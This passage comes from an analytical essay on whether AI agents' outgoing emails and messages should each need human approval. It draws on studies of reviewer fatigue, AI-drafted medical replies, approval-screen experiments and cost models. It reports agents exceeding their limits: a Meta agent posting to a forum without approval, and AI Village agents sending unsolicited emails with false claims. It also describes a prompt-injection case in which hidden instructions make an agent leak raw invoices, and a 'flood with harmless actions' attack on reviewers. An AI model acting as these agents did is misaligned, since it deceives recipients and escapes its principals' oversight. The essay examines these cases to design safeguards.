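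*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 incident reports, 80 of which involved users who had switched to automatic approval, in some cases because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. Prompts that showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files contributed to the incidents in 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval.

If a firm requires approval for every outbound message but lets employees switch the requirement off, many probably will, but that doesn't mean they no longer want to be asked. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. If an agent stopped asking about emails to a supplier after 20 quick approvals, it could be learning from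 approvals of emails that nobody had read.

As people gain experience with an agent, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. Resilient Cyber reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, and that the share passes 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. Stepping in later can work for code, because a developer can often restore an earlier version, but it works badly for email, as Gillespie found when the agent sent the card details before anyone could stop it.

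Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automatic check in real work. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, scoring the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Deleting rows from a live database counted as 7 out of 10 for severity. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check.

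These users were working on their own projects, which answers one objection to the experiment. But they also chose whether to approve each command, and those who did may have been doing different tasks from those who didn't. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag minor problems more readily in automatic sessions, the share of those flagged sessions with serious harm will be smaller even if serious harm is just as common. The comparison gives the experiment some support but would not be enough evidence on its own.

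### Readable requests can still mislead

People do considerably better when they can understand the request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each of 18 actions that an imaginary assistant proposed during a day of errands and travel. The prompts described each action in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 60 per cent of those.

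Two of the seven were messages to outsiders: a public post announcing that the user was travelling, which 21 per cent of participants approved, and a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88 per cent approved. Nobody had asked for the call, but it sounds helpful and would probably do no harm, so many of those approvals may have been sensible. The public post is therefore the better test of how well people review.

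Private details in a friendly message are harder to spot than the risk in a public post, which anyone can read. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, gave each of 300 people one of six situations, such as replying to a friend who wants help with a job application. Participants wrote their own message, read one by an AI agent, and said whether they preferred theirs, preferred the agent's or thought both were good. All the agent's messages contained sensitive details. The one to the friend, for example, revealed another candidate's traumatic experience.

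The researchers didn't mention privacy until participants had chosen, then asked them how harmful disclosing each detail would be. On average, participants' own drafts had revealed 15.7 per cent of the details they considered harmful to disclose. Of the participants, 48 per cent had preferred the agent's message or thought both were good. If all of them had sent the agent's version, the share revealed would have risen to 55 per cent. Counting only those who strictly preferred the agent's message, it would have been 38.4 per cent. These people had rated the harm themselves, so they were failing by their own standards.

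Most participants cited things like tone and wording as reasons for their choice. Only 28 per cent both chose their own draft and mentioned privacy as a reason, although 64 per cent had said they would rather review an agent's message than let it go out automatically.

Choosing between two drafts isn't quite the same as approving one, and Zhang and colleagues picked cases in which the agent leaked everything it could. The models were also much weaker than today's. A newer agent may well leak less often, but that wouldn't make its user any better at noticing the leaks that remain.

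### Doctors and AI-drafted replies

Many health systems now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, which a doctor then reads, edits and sends. Biro and colleagues (2025), in the journal npj Digital Medicine, tested how well this works. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four:

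- a misspelled medicine name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* examined whether 20 doctors would correct the errors in four AI-generated drafts. On average, the doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error. Between 35 and 45 per cent sent the faulty drafts unedited, and others made edits but left the error in. Three quarters of the doctors nevertheless thought the drafts were safe to use.

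The study was small and the patients were fictitious, so the doctors had less reason to be careful than they would at work. But they were experts reading ordinary English in their own field, and they had far fewer items to review than Anthropic's testers, so unreadable commands and long sessions can't explain their mistakes. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have lulled the doctors into trusting the rest.

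Doctors seem far more critical in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they used. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,570 drafts at Stanford and found that clinicians had used only 132, about 8 per cent, compared with the 97 per cent approval rate for coding commands. The difference may be that a doctor who dislikes a draft can ignore it and write the reply, which was the doctor's job anyway, while a manager who rejects an agent's email has to take back a task that the agent was supposed to handle.

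The Stanford drafts also hint at which errors get through. Chen and colleagues used a model to label errors and found an average of 0.27 in each draft clinicians used and 0.69 in each draft they discarded. Clinicians were good at avoiding conspicuous errors, such as the wrong patient's name or data from someone else's chart. Subtler errors, such as failing to say that a problem needed urgent attention, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. But the increase was only about one percentage point, and with 132 used drafts, it could come from one or two messages. The model's labels also matched a doctor's exactly in only half of the 100 messages the doctor checked.

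Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a later, larger study of the drafts themselves, in which researchers used 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors to judge AI-written replies against real ones.

A reviewed draft can still be better than what a person would have written alone. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing an AI draft. The surgeons left more than three quarters of the drafts unchanged. Other surgeons in the group then rated the answers without knowing how they had been produced, and marked 14 of the unaided answers as harmful, compared with seven of those that began as editable drafts. People also make mistakes in the messages they write themselves, though the study is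 poor evidence that the surgeons checked the drafts carefully.

Review can work well in the right conditions. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. Errors were common in those notes, so reviewers had good reason to look for them. A clinician checking a note may also remember what was said and be able to compare the note with it.

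### What a draft doesn't show

Someone reviewing an agent's email usually lacks such a comparison. Suppose the purchasing agent's draft to the supplier reads: "Our order of 400 units is due on 14 March. Could you deliver it a week early? Another supplier has offered us the same part at £3.10. I attach our revised forecast."

The manager can see that the email is polite, is going to the right supplier and doesn't promise to pay more. But the manager can't tell from the email alone whether the order is actually for 500 units, or whether the price comes from a quote that the other supplier gave in confidence. The forecast may not be attached, or the attached file may include a second sheet listing every customer. The manager could find each of these problems by opening the order, the quote and the file, but that would mean redoing most of the work of writing the email.

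Omissions are even harder to catch, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't in the draft. If the delivery address has changed since the order was placed, the email should probably mention it, but nothing in it will remind the manager of the change.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around this problem in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

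Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in one of four versions of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
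| The same facts, organised around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Organising the facts may have helped further, but with 20 people per version, that difference could easily be chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of unsafe requests and took about twice as long as with the short description. When the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers did no better with the organised version than with the log.

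### What helps reviewers

The evidence is mixed on whether asking less often, the obvious remedy for fatigue, helps people review better. Anthropic's testers did worse after many prompts. But in the study of errands and travel, people who answered about ten prompts approved more of the unrequested actions put to them than people who answered all 18. Those who answered fewer prompts approved 46 per cent of these actions when a model had handled the other actions, and 67 per cent when users' own rules had. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. The groups also differed in other ways, and some participants may have assumed the system had already dealt with anything dangerous.

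The proportion of requests that are bad may matter more. The studies used very different tasks, but reviewers generally caught more problems when problems were more common.

| Study | Bad items | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 14% |
| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 | About 33% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |

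If this pattern holds for email, it counts against requiring approval for every message. A competent agent might write one bad message in several hundred, so bad messages would be a tiny share of what a reviewer saw. Exempting thank-you notes and routine confirmations would leave fewer requests, and a larger share of them would deserve a refusal. But none of these four studies varied only the share of bad items, so the pattern may have other causes.

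The evidence for improving approval screens is stronger. Hossain and colleagues found fewer unsafe approvals when the screen gave the exact details of an action. For an email, those details should include every recipient. A screen that said "Send request for quotes to three law firms" would have hidden the problem with the email to the three lawyers, but one that showed all three addresses in a single "To" field might have exposed it. The screen should also expand group addresses, since a mailing list called "project team" could include a client.

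It would also help to mark the parts of a message where mistakes matter most, such as prices, dates, promises and attachments, and to link each fact to its source document. In the email to the supplier, a reviewer could then click "£3.10" and see that it came from a quote marked "confidential", which the sentence doesn't show. But reviewers may stop reading whatever the system hasn't marked. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause the overreliance it was meant to prevent. They take the facts from a separate record of the agent's actions, because an agent misled by hidden instructions could also give a misleading account of what it did.

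An approval screen can't show knowledge that nobody has written down. A surgeon in the cataract study explained that a villager who swims in a well needs a different answer about swimming after the operation than someone from the city who uses a pool. Chen and colleagues found that their model tended to miss breaches of clinic procedure, some of which staff knew about but had never documented. This suggests that approval requests should go to the person who deals with the recipient, rather than to whoever is free.

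The evidence that such reviewers catch more is indirect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

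People also don't always correct a draft when they know better. One cataract surgeon read a draft telling patients that they could wash their hair a week after the operation. The surgeon would have advised two weeks, but left the draft alone because it was "not completely wrong".

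## What approving everything costs

Requiring approval for every message has four main drawbacks. Someone has to read the messages, recipients have to wait, work stops when nobody is there to approve messages, and some users get annoyed enough to turn the requirement off. How serious these drawbacks are depends mostly on how many messages the agent sends and whether a person would otherwise have written them.

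### Reading time

The closest measured case to approving every message comes from hospitals. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital whose software drafted replies to patients but couldn't send them without a clinician's review. When clinicians kept a substantial part of the draft, a reply took a median of 153 seconds, compared with 157 when they wrote their own. They spent less time writing (74 seconds against 88) but more time reading before they began (53 against 34). The clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the two sets of messages may have differed.

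Other hospitals report similar results. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) found that drafts increased doctors' reading time by about 22 per cent without significantly changing their reply time. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital administration, cites a pilot that saved support staff 23 seconds per reply but clinicians only three.

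An agent may also write messages that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* describes a New York health system whose software drafted a reply to every patient message, although 80 per cent of those messages never received a response. The unnecessary drafts gave staff more to read.

A manager who only clicks "approve" or "reject" should be faster than a doctor who edits. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, decisions took a median of 16 to 39 seconds, depending on the screen. One dollar per review is therefore a reasonable round figure, since it pays for a minute of work at $60 an hour. A less detailed screen could lower the cost, but reviewers who saw less also caught less.

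### Delay and unattended hours

The person who has to approve a message may be in a meeting or asleep. In SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of logs from the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the median wait for a user's next message is about 86 seconds, but one in ten waits lasts more than about 15 minutes and one in a hundred more than 11 hours. Waits of over an hour account for about 90 per cent of the idle time.

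These users were deciding what to ask for next rather than approving a request, but in both cases the agent can't continue until someone comes back to the screen. Measured delays for scheduling agents are hard to find, so I use the coding logs as a rough guide. Suppose an agent needs three emails to arrange a meeting, and each waits for approval about as long as coding agents wait for their users. If the waits are independent, the chance that at least one email waits more than 15 minutes is about 27 per cent. A delay that long could lose a slot for a meeting that afternoon, though it would hardly matter for one next month.

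In the same collection, SyFI TraceLab reports that the average delay around a Codex tool call, including any wait for approval, was at most 1.38 seconds. This is evidence that approval can be quick, but many of those calls probably ran without anyone being asked, so the figure is a poor guide to the delay if a person had to approve every call.

Waiting for approval is a bigger problem overnight than during the working day. If the purchasing manager works in Britain and the supplier in Taiwan, their working days barely overlap. An agent that can send messages without approval could answer the supplier's questions overnight and settle the delivery date before the manager wakes up. If the manager must approve every message, each answer waits until morning in Britain, when the supplier is about to go home, so three questions could take three days.

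Companies already use agents this way for internal work. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has finished code changes ready for review in the morning. Anthropic also reports that business users of its automatic check submit about 25 per cent more code changes, though people who choose it may be heavier users anyway.

### Switching approval off

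Requiring approval for every message annoys users, and that annoyance weakens the safeguard, because someone who turns off approval to avoid reviewing thank-you notes also turns it off for contracts. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted automatic checking because approval requests were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether.

*Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes a user who updates a project tracker through ChatGPT, has to confirm every change, and always says yes. The user asks for a setting that would stop the requests, but would put external sharing in a different category from routine updates. People who want fewer requests may still want to be asked about messages to outsiders.

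### Why a support agent loses more than an assistant

If an assistant sends ten emails a day, its user spends perhaps ten minutes reviewing them. If the hospital studies apply here, the user may save little time on the writing itself. But the agent has also searched the mailbox and found the order, and the user still benefits from that work when every email needs approval.

A support agent is meant to answer customers without using staff time. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 680,676 customer service chats from August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. An average chat had about seven rounds and took just over four minutes of a worker's active time. If a worker had to approve each of an agent's replies and spent 16 seconds on each, the fastest median in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, approval would take nearly two minutes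 per chat. That is almost half the time a worker needs to handle a chat without an agent. Approving a thousand chats would take more than 30 hours. Customers waited less than 15 seconds for a reply on average, and approval alone would make them wait at least 16 seconds.

Alibaba let the agent send replies without approval while workers supervised its chats and took over when an algorithm flagged a problem or they noticed one themselves. The agent saved time only in the chats it finished alone, which were 64.6 per cent shorter than comparable chats handled by people. Chats that a worker took over were 10 to 41 per cent longer.

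But customers rated the chats that the agent finished alone 0.86 points lower on a five-point scale. They were no more likely to come back with the same problem, and Wang and colleagues suspect the agent's manner was the reason for the lower ratings. A worker approving replies might have stopped a cold answer to an angry customer, but might equally have approved it because the facts were right. The agent dates from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

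Klarna, a Swedish payments company, estimates that its AI assistant has saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). Its customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024, according to a stock-market filing quoted by Fintech Takes. The assistant launched only in February 2024, so it can't explain the 2023 fall, which was the larger of the two. Much of the assistant's savings, whatever their true size, would disappear if employees had to read every answer.

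In sales, requiring approval for every message may mean that some customers get no reply. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at a large online retailer that had too few staff to answer the questions shoppers asked before buying. These shoppers used to get a notice that customer service was unavailable. When a chatbot answered them instead, at any hour, sales rose by 16.3 per cent. Approving every answer would have taken staff the retailer didn't have.

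The retailer also used AI to write marketing notifications, producing nearly 2.7 million versions, compared with about 2,000 written by employees. At five seconds each, reading them all would take 3,750 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Fang and colleagues found no detectable effect on sales from the AI-written notifications. Requiring approval would therefore have made the project impossible, but the retailer would have lost very little.

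*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that an AI sales agent turned about as many conversations into purchases as human sales staff did, at 1.8 per cent of the cost per conversation. The company that sells the agent ran the trial, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But if approving the agent's replies took a person even a quarter of the time staff usually spend on a conversation, the cost would rise to about 27 per cent of what a conversation with human staff costs.

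### When a review is worth its cost

By the test given earlier, a message deserves a review when the chance of an error times the loss times the catch rate exceeds the cost of the review. With the loss written as *L* instead of *H*, that is

*p* × *L* × *c* > *r*.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a version of this rule for agents that can either act or hand a decision to a person. They assume the person is always right (*c* = 1), in which case the agent should ask whenever the chance of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of the person's time. They also point out that an agent that always asks "never reduces the human workload it was meant to replace".

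An agent could estimate *p* itself and use the test to decide when to ask. The eight models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested did this badly. Most overestimated their accuracy, and they differed widely in how sure they had to be before acting. Some acted when they were barely more likely to be right than wrong, while others usually asked even when almost certain. These were mostly small or older models. Training one of them to do the calculation explicitly made its decisions almost perfect, provided it was told how accurate its predictions were. A firm that wants to use the test would do better to estimate *p* from a sample of past messages than to rely on the agent's estimate.

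The cost of a review also rises when reviewers are busy. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people checking AI output, includes in the cost of each check the extra wait for everything behind it in the queue. If every message needs approval, an urgent reply to a customer can wait behind 20 thank-you notes. The delay hardly matters for an assistant with one user and ten emails a day, but for a support team it can make *r* much larger than the reviewer's wages.

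### An illustrative week

Suppose a firm's agent sends 200 messages a week and reviewing each one costs $1. 190 of the messages are routine, each with a 1 per cent chance of an error that costs $20. The other ten are consequential, each with a 5 per cent chance of an error that costs $2,000. These numbers are invented. Without review, the firm should expect to lose $38 a week on the routine messages and $1,000 on the consequential ones.

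The first row below uses the catch rates of Anthropic's testers late and early in a session. The second row uses rates for a hypothetical, much better reviewer.

| | Review all 200, for $200 | Review only the ten, for $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor attention | $52 saved (5% caught) | $170 saved (17% caught) |
| Good attention | $830 saved (80% caught) | $800 saved (80% caught) |

If reviewers are inattentive, blanket approval costs almost four times what it saves. If they are attentive, it saves more than it costs, but reviewing only the ten is still better, because the other 190 reviews cost $190 and save $30. Each of those routine messages carries a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, an expected loss of 20 cents, and takes $1 to review, so even a reviewer who caught every error would cost five times what they saved.

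The first row also assumes that reading more messages makes reviewers worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores that assumption in a simulation of 125 actions by coding agents. In one version, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to 20 per cent. If this reviewer checks every action, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones get through, but that falls to 42 per cent if the reviewer checks only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions.

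Turan says this follows from the assumed fatigue and isn't evidence about real people. The best share to review is also high because about two thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous. Far fewer of an office agent's messages would be bad, so if reviewers do tire in this way, the best share to review would probably be much smaller.

The simulation also suggests a way to attack blanket approval. An attacker who puts 50 harmless actions before a malicious one gets it approved 40 per cent of the time if 88 per cent of routine actions are sent for review, but the attack fails if only 26 per cent are. Anyone who can email a company's agent could try this by sending a series of routine enquiries, each producing a reply for someone to approve.

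### Routine messages that aren't routine

The example assumes that the firm knows which ten messages are consequential, but mistaking a consequential message for a routine one changes the result. Suppose one in every 1,000 messages graded routine, such as a thank-you note that mentions an unannounced merger, causes a $5,000 loss. This adds an expected loss of $5 to each routine message, or $950 a week, nearly as much as the firm stands to lose on the ten consequential messages.

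Reviewing the 190 routine messages costs $190. At an 80 per cent catch rate, it now saves about $790, so reviewing everything pays. At 5 per cent, it saves about $49, which still doesn't cover the cost. Reviewing these messages breaks even at a catch rate of about 19 per cent.

The better the reviewer, the rarer these hidden losses can be before routine reviews stop being worthwhile:

| Catch rate | Routine reviews pay if a $5,000 loss hides in more than |
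|---|---|
| 5% | 1 message in 250 |
| 17% | 1 in 880 |
| 33% | 1 in 1,800 |
| 60% | 1 in 3,400 |
| 80% | 1 in 4,800 |

A firm choosing between the policies also has to consider how the extra reading affects the ten consequential reviews. Suppose there is one hidden loss in 1,000, and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of bad messages when there are only ten to read. Blanket approval is then the better policy as long as the reviewer still catches more than about 50 per cent with 200 to read, so some fatigue is tolerable if grading fails this often. But even if reviewers keep catching 80 per cent, blanket approval loses its advantage once about 43 per cent of employees have turned it off, assuming that nobody turns off approval for the ten.

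These figures probably overstate how well blanket approval works, because they assume that reviewers catch misgraded messages as often as other messages. A message that a rule wrongly grades as routine may look routine to a person too. The manager who skims 190 harmless notes has little reason to slow down at the one that mentions the merger, unless they know the merger is secret.

A firm can measure both the reviewers' catch rate, *c*, and how often grading fails. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known-bad items into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. To estimate how often grading fails, the firm could have someone with plenty of time read a random sample of messages sent as routine. But if hidden losses are as rare as one in 1,000, a sample of 200 would usually contain none, so a reliable estimate could take months.

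*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* accepts that reviewers have limited capacity and that automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, but it still calls for human review of all external actions, whatever their stakes. Based on the numbers above, this policy is sensible if reviewers are attentive and rules often miss hidden risks, and wasteful otherwise.

One compromise is to review only a share of the routine messages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the case in which unreviewed errors lead to further errors, as when an agent misstates a delivery date and then plans later emails around it. Each extra unreviewed action therefore adds more expected harm than the last. The model's best policy is to review about a fifth of actions when the basic harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, and all of them when that harm exceeds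 the cost. The model assumes that review is completely effective, which real review isn't, so the case for checking everything is weaker than the model implies.

Two people could therefore agree on every price in the example and still choose different policies. Someone should favour blanket approval if they think that reviewers read carefully and that the grading rules often misjudge messages, and graded approval if they think the opposite.

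### Losses that fall on outsiders

The firm in the example counts only its own losses. Adding outsiders' losses to *L* can change the result for routine messages. With a 1 per cent chance of error and an 80 per cent catch rate, a $1 review is worth paying for once *L* exceeds $125. A firm that counts only its own $20 loss won't pay for it. But if each bad message also costs outsiders $150 on average, *L* is $170, the review saves $1.36 and the firm should pay for it. At a 5 per cent catch rate, the same review saves less than nine cents, so it isn't worth $1 even when outsiders' losses are included.

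Review also inconveniences outsiders, who have to wait longer for a reply. If the delay causes each recipient 50 cents' worth of inconvenience, *r* rises to $1.50 and the review is no longer worthwhile. A supplier who can wait until tomorrow may not be inconvenienced at all, but a traveller at an airport who needs to know whether a ticket is still valid could miss the flight.

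## Grading by recipient

Exempting routine messages from approval only works if a rule can identify them. The recipient's address is the easiest thing to base a rule on, because software can check it without understanding the text. In the simplest version, the agent sends internal messages freely but needs a person's approval for external ones.

Google's *Require approval for flows* describes a setting in Workspace Studio, the company's tool for automating office tasks. It lets administrators make users approve any step that shares data outside the organisation, such as adding content to a file or messaging an external group. MultiMail's *Graduated Oversight for AI Email Agents* includes sample code that automatically approves email to internal recipients and leaves the rest to a human reviewer.

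### Checking the address

The firm starts with a list of domains it trusts, which may contain only its own. Nylas, which sells email software to developers, publishes a function that checks addresses against such a list. The function converts every address in the "to", "cc" and "bcc" fields to lower case and looks up whatever follows the last @. If any domain is missing from the list, it blocks the whole message. A grading rule would work the same way but hold the message for approval. An email to nine colleagues and an unlisted supplier would wait, because the supplier would read the same text as everyone else.

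The domain has to match exactly, because a rule that only checked whether an address ended in "ourfirm.com" would also accept "notourfirm.com", which a stranger could register. The visible address fields may also be incomplete, and they can differ from the delivery addresses that mail servers pass to each other. Nylas offers a second check on its own servers that includes those delivery addresses.

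### Why colleagues get more latitude

Employees usually owe their employer a duty of confidence, so a colleague who receives the wrong price list shouldn't pass it on, and the firm can discipline one who does. A supplier may have no such duty unless a contract creates one. Mistakes are also easier to correct inside a firm, because the manager can phone the colleague and an administrator can often delete the email before anyone opens it. If an internal message does cause harm, most of the loss falls on the employer, which chose to use the agent, rather than on outsiders who had no say.

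The business-software company Zoho follows this reasoning in its advice on approval. It rates internal email as less risky than external email, known contacts as less risky than new ones, and bulk mail as much riskier than single messages. These ratings are sensible on average, but some internal messages can do a lot of damage.

### Internal messages that do harm

A law firm may act for two companies bidding for the same business, and keep each team of lawyers from seeing the other's papers. If an agent emails one team's valuation to the other, a rule that requires approval only for addresses outside the firm's domain lets the email through. The lawyers' duty of confidence doesn't help, because the harm is done once the other team sees the valuation.

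A firm can build some of these walls into its mail system. Google's *Recipient policies and controls* lists a setting that blocks email between specific groups of users. But the firm has to keep the groups up to date as people change teams, and base the rule on both the person the agent is working for and the recipient.

A shared chat channel has no email domain to check, and it may include guests from other firms. Mailing lists can hide outsiders too. The system therefore has to look up everyone who can read the message and treat it as external if any of them is an outsider. Even a correct classification can become outdated, because in some chat products a guest who joins next week can read what the agent posted today.

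Internal messages can also do harm without revealing anything. In an incident at Meta that became public in March 2026, an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer was supposed to see the answer, but the agent posted it on the forum without the engineer's approval. The employee who had asked the question followed the incorrect advice, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

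The basic facts are well supported, because The Information, which broke the story, saw internal messages and an incident report, and Meta confirmed the incident. How much the agent was to blame is less clear. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had only answered a question. Clayton added that the employee knew the answer came from a bot and could have prevented the incident by checking it. Another account, from an employee who spoke to The Information, is that other security problems made the incident worse (Privacy Guides, *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent*, 2026).

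A rule that exempts internal messages would have let this answer through, because the forum was internal. A blanket approval requirement would probably have covered it, since the forum's readers were outside the system the agent was deployed in. But approval might not have prevented the harm, because the engineer would have had to notice that the advice was wrong, and might have posted it anyway. The Verge suggests that a person might have tested the advice before sharing it, but also says it isn't clear whether the engineer meant to post the answer publicly.

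### First contact

The most useful distinction among external messages is between replying to someone and writing to them first. A supplier in an existing thread has provided an address and expects an answer, whereas a stranger isn't expecting a message and the agent may have guessed the address. Exempting replies to people who wrote first would also remove most of the approval work for a support agent, which seldom needs to start a conversation.

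The AI Village, an experiment run by the non-profit Sage, shows what can happen when agents contact people who haven't written to them. The agents, built on several companies' models, pursue goals that the organisers set, and each has its own computer and Gmail account. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in 2025 in which four of the agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false claims. For example, the charity Heifer International had turned down a tool the agents had built for checking whether people qualify for benefits, but the agents then told others that Heifer had "validated" it. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

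On 22 December 2025, the organisers asked the agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could, and to get confirmation that people appreciated them. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to software developers and educators. According to its day-by-day account, which was written by a Claude model and may contain errors, one agent sent 24 on the first day.

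On Christmas Day, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed what happened from the project's public logs. The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which can reveal an author's email address even if their profile hides it. It wrote the email over several sessions, then confirmed that Gmail had displayed "Message sent" and that the Sent folder had gone from 58 emails to 59. The log entries Willison quotes don't show it trying to find out whether Pike would want the email.

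The email praised Pike's work and warned that the project publishes conversations with its agents by default, so even a private complaint might have ended up online. Pike wrote on Bluesky, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry", and attacked the money and equipment that go into AI. Another programmer, Dan Abramov, told the agents that spamming people isn't kindness. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied "Stop." At least one recipient, a chair-caning business, sent a warm reply.

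A content check would probably not have stopped the email to Pike, because it was polite and revealed no secrets. A rule that held the first message to each new recipient for human approval would have stopped both that email and the one to van Rossum.

Adam Binksmith, who helped create the project, told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. Soon afterwards he also banned them from commenting or proposing code changes on GitHub. He conceded in a reply to Willison that the organisers should probably have acted when the agents were emailing charities.

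The organisers now allow some first contact, as Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*. Before an agent contacts a real person or posts on a site meant for people, it must submit the recipient and the text for approval. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote first or to contact AIs outside the Village. The organisers approve a request only if the message would substantially benefit the recipient, because they found that agents often overestimated that benefit or didn't consider it. A manager approving an email to a supplier would more naturally ask whether the email is good for the firm.

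This safeguard depends on the agents' cooperation. As Willison noted about the original ban, an agent with unrestricted use of a computer could sign up for a free email account elsewhere.

### Other differences among outsiders

The number of recipients matters because one mistake in a bulk email reaches everyone on the list. The email-marketing company Sequenzy suggests letting an agent email up to 100 people without approval if its other checks pass. Larger mailings need approval, and those to more than 1,000 people also need a scheduled delay. These thresholds are meant for a firm's subscribers and would be far too high for emails to strangers.

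Counting the recipients of each message would also have missed the AI Village emails, which the agents wrote separately. A limit over time would work better, but it would have to be low. Nylas suggests starting with 50 messages an hour and 200 a day for each mailbox, to stop an agent stuck in a loop. The agent that sent 24 thank-you emails in a day would have stayed well within both limits. A separate cap on new recipients, perhaps five a day, would have caught it.

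Some recipients can do more with a message than others. A journalist can publish it, and a regulator or police force can open an inquiry that the principal can't stop. If ChatGPT had really emailed the FBI, as in an unconfirmed story reported by IBTimes UK, a retraction might not have ended the matter. Private individuals can cause the sender less trouble, but they are also less able to protect themselves, because they have to handle unexpected enquiries without the staff a company may have.

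Software can recognise some government addresses by their domain, but it can't reliably tell a freelance journalist with a Gmail account from a private person. Holding the first message to any unknown outsider for human approval would be safer than relying on a list of sensitive recipients.

The AI Village's exemption for contact with outside AIs is understandable, because another agent won't be annoyed by an unwanted message. Exempting agents saves people's time, but it doesn't protect the principal's secrets or money, since the other agent may pass on what it reads to the firm it works for or accept an offer within seconds. The exemption therefore suits a public experiment much better than a purchasing department.

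### Allowlists and reply-only rules

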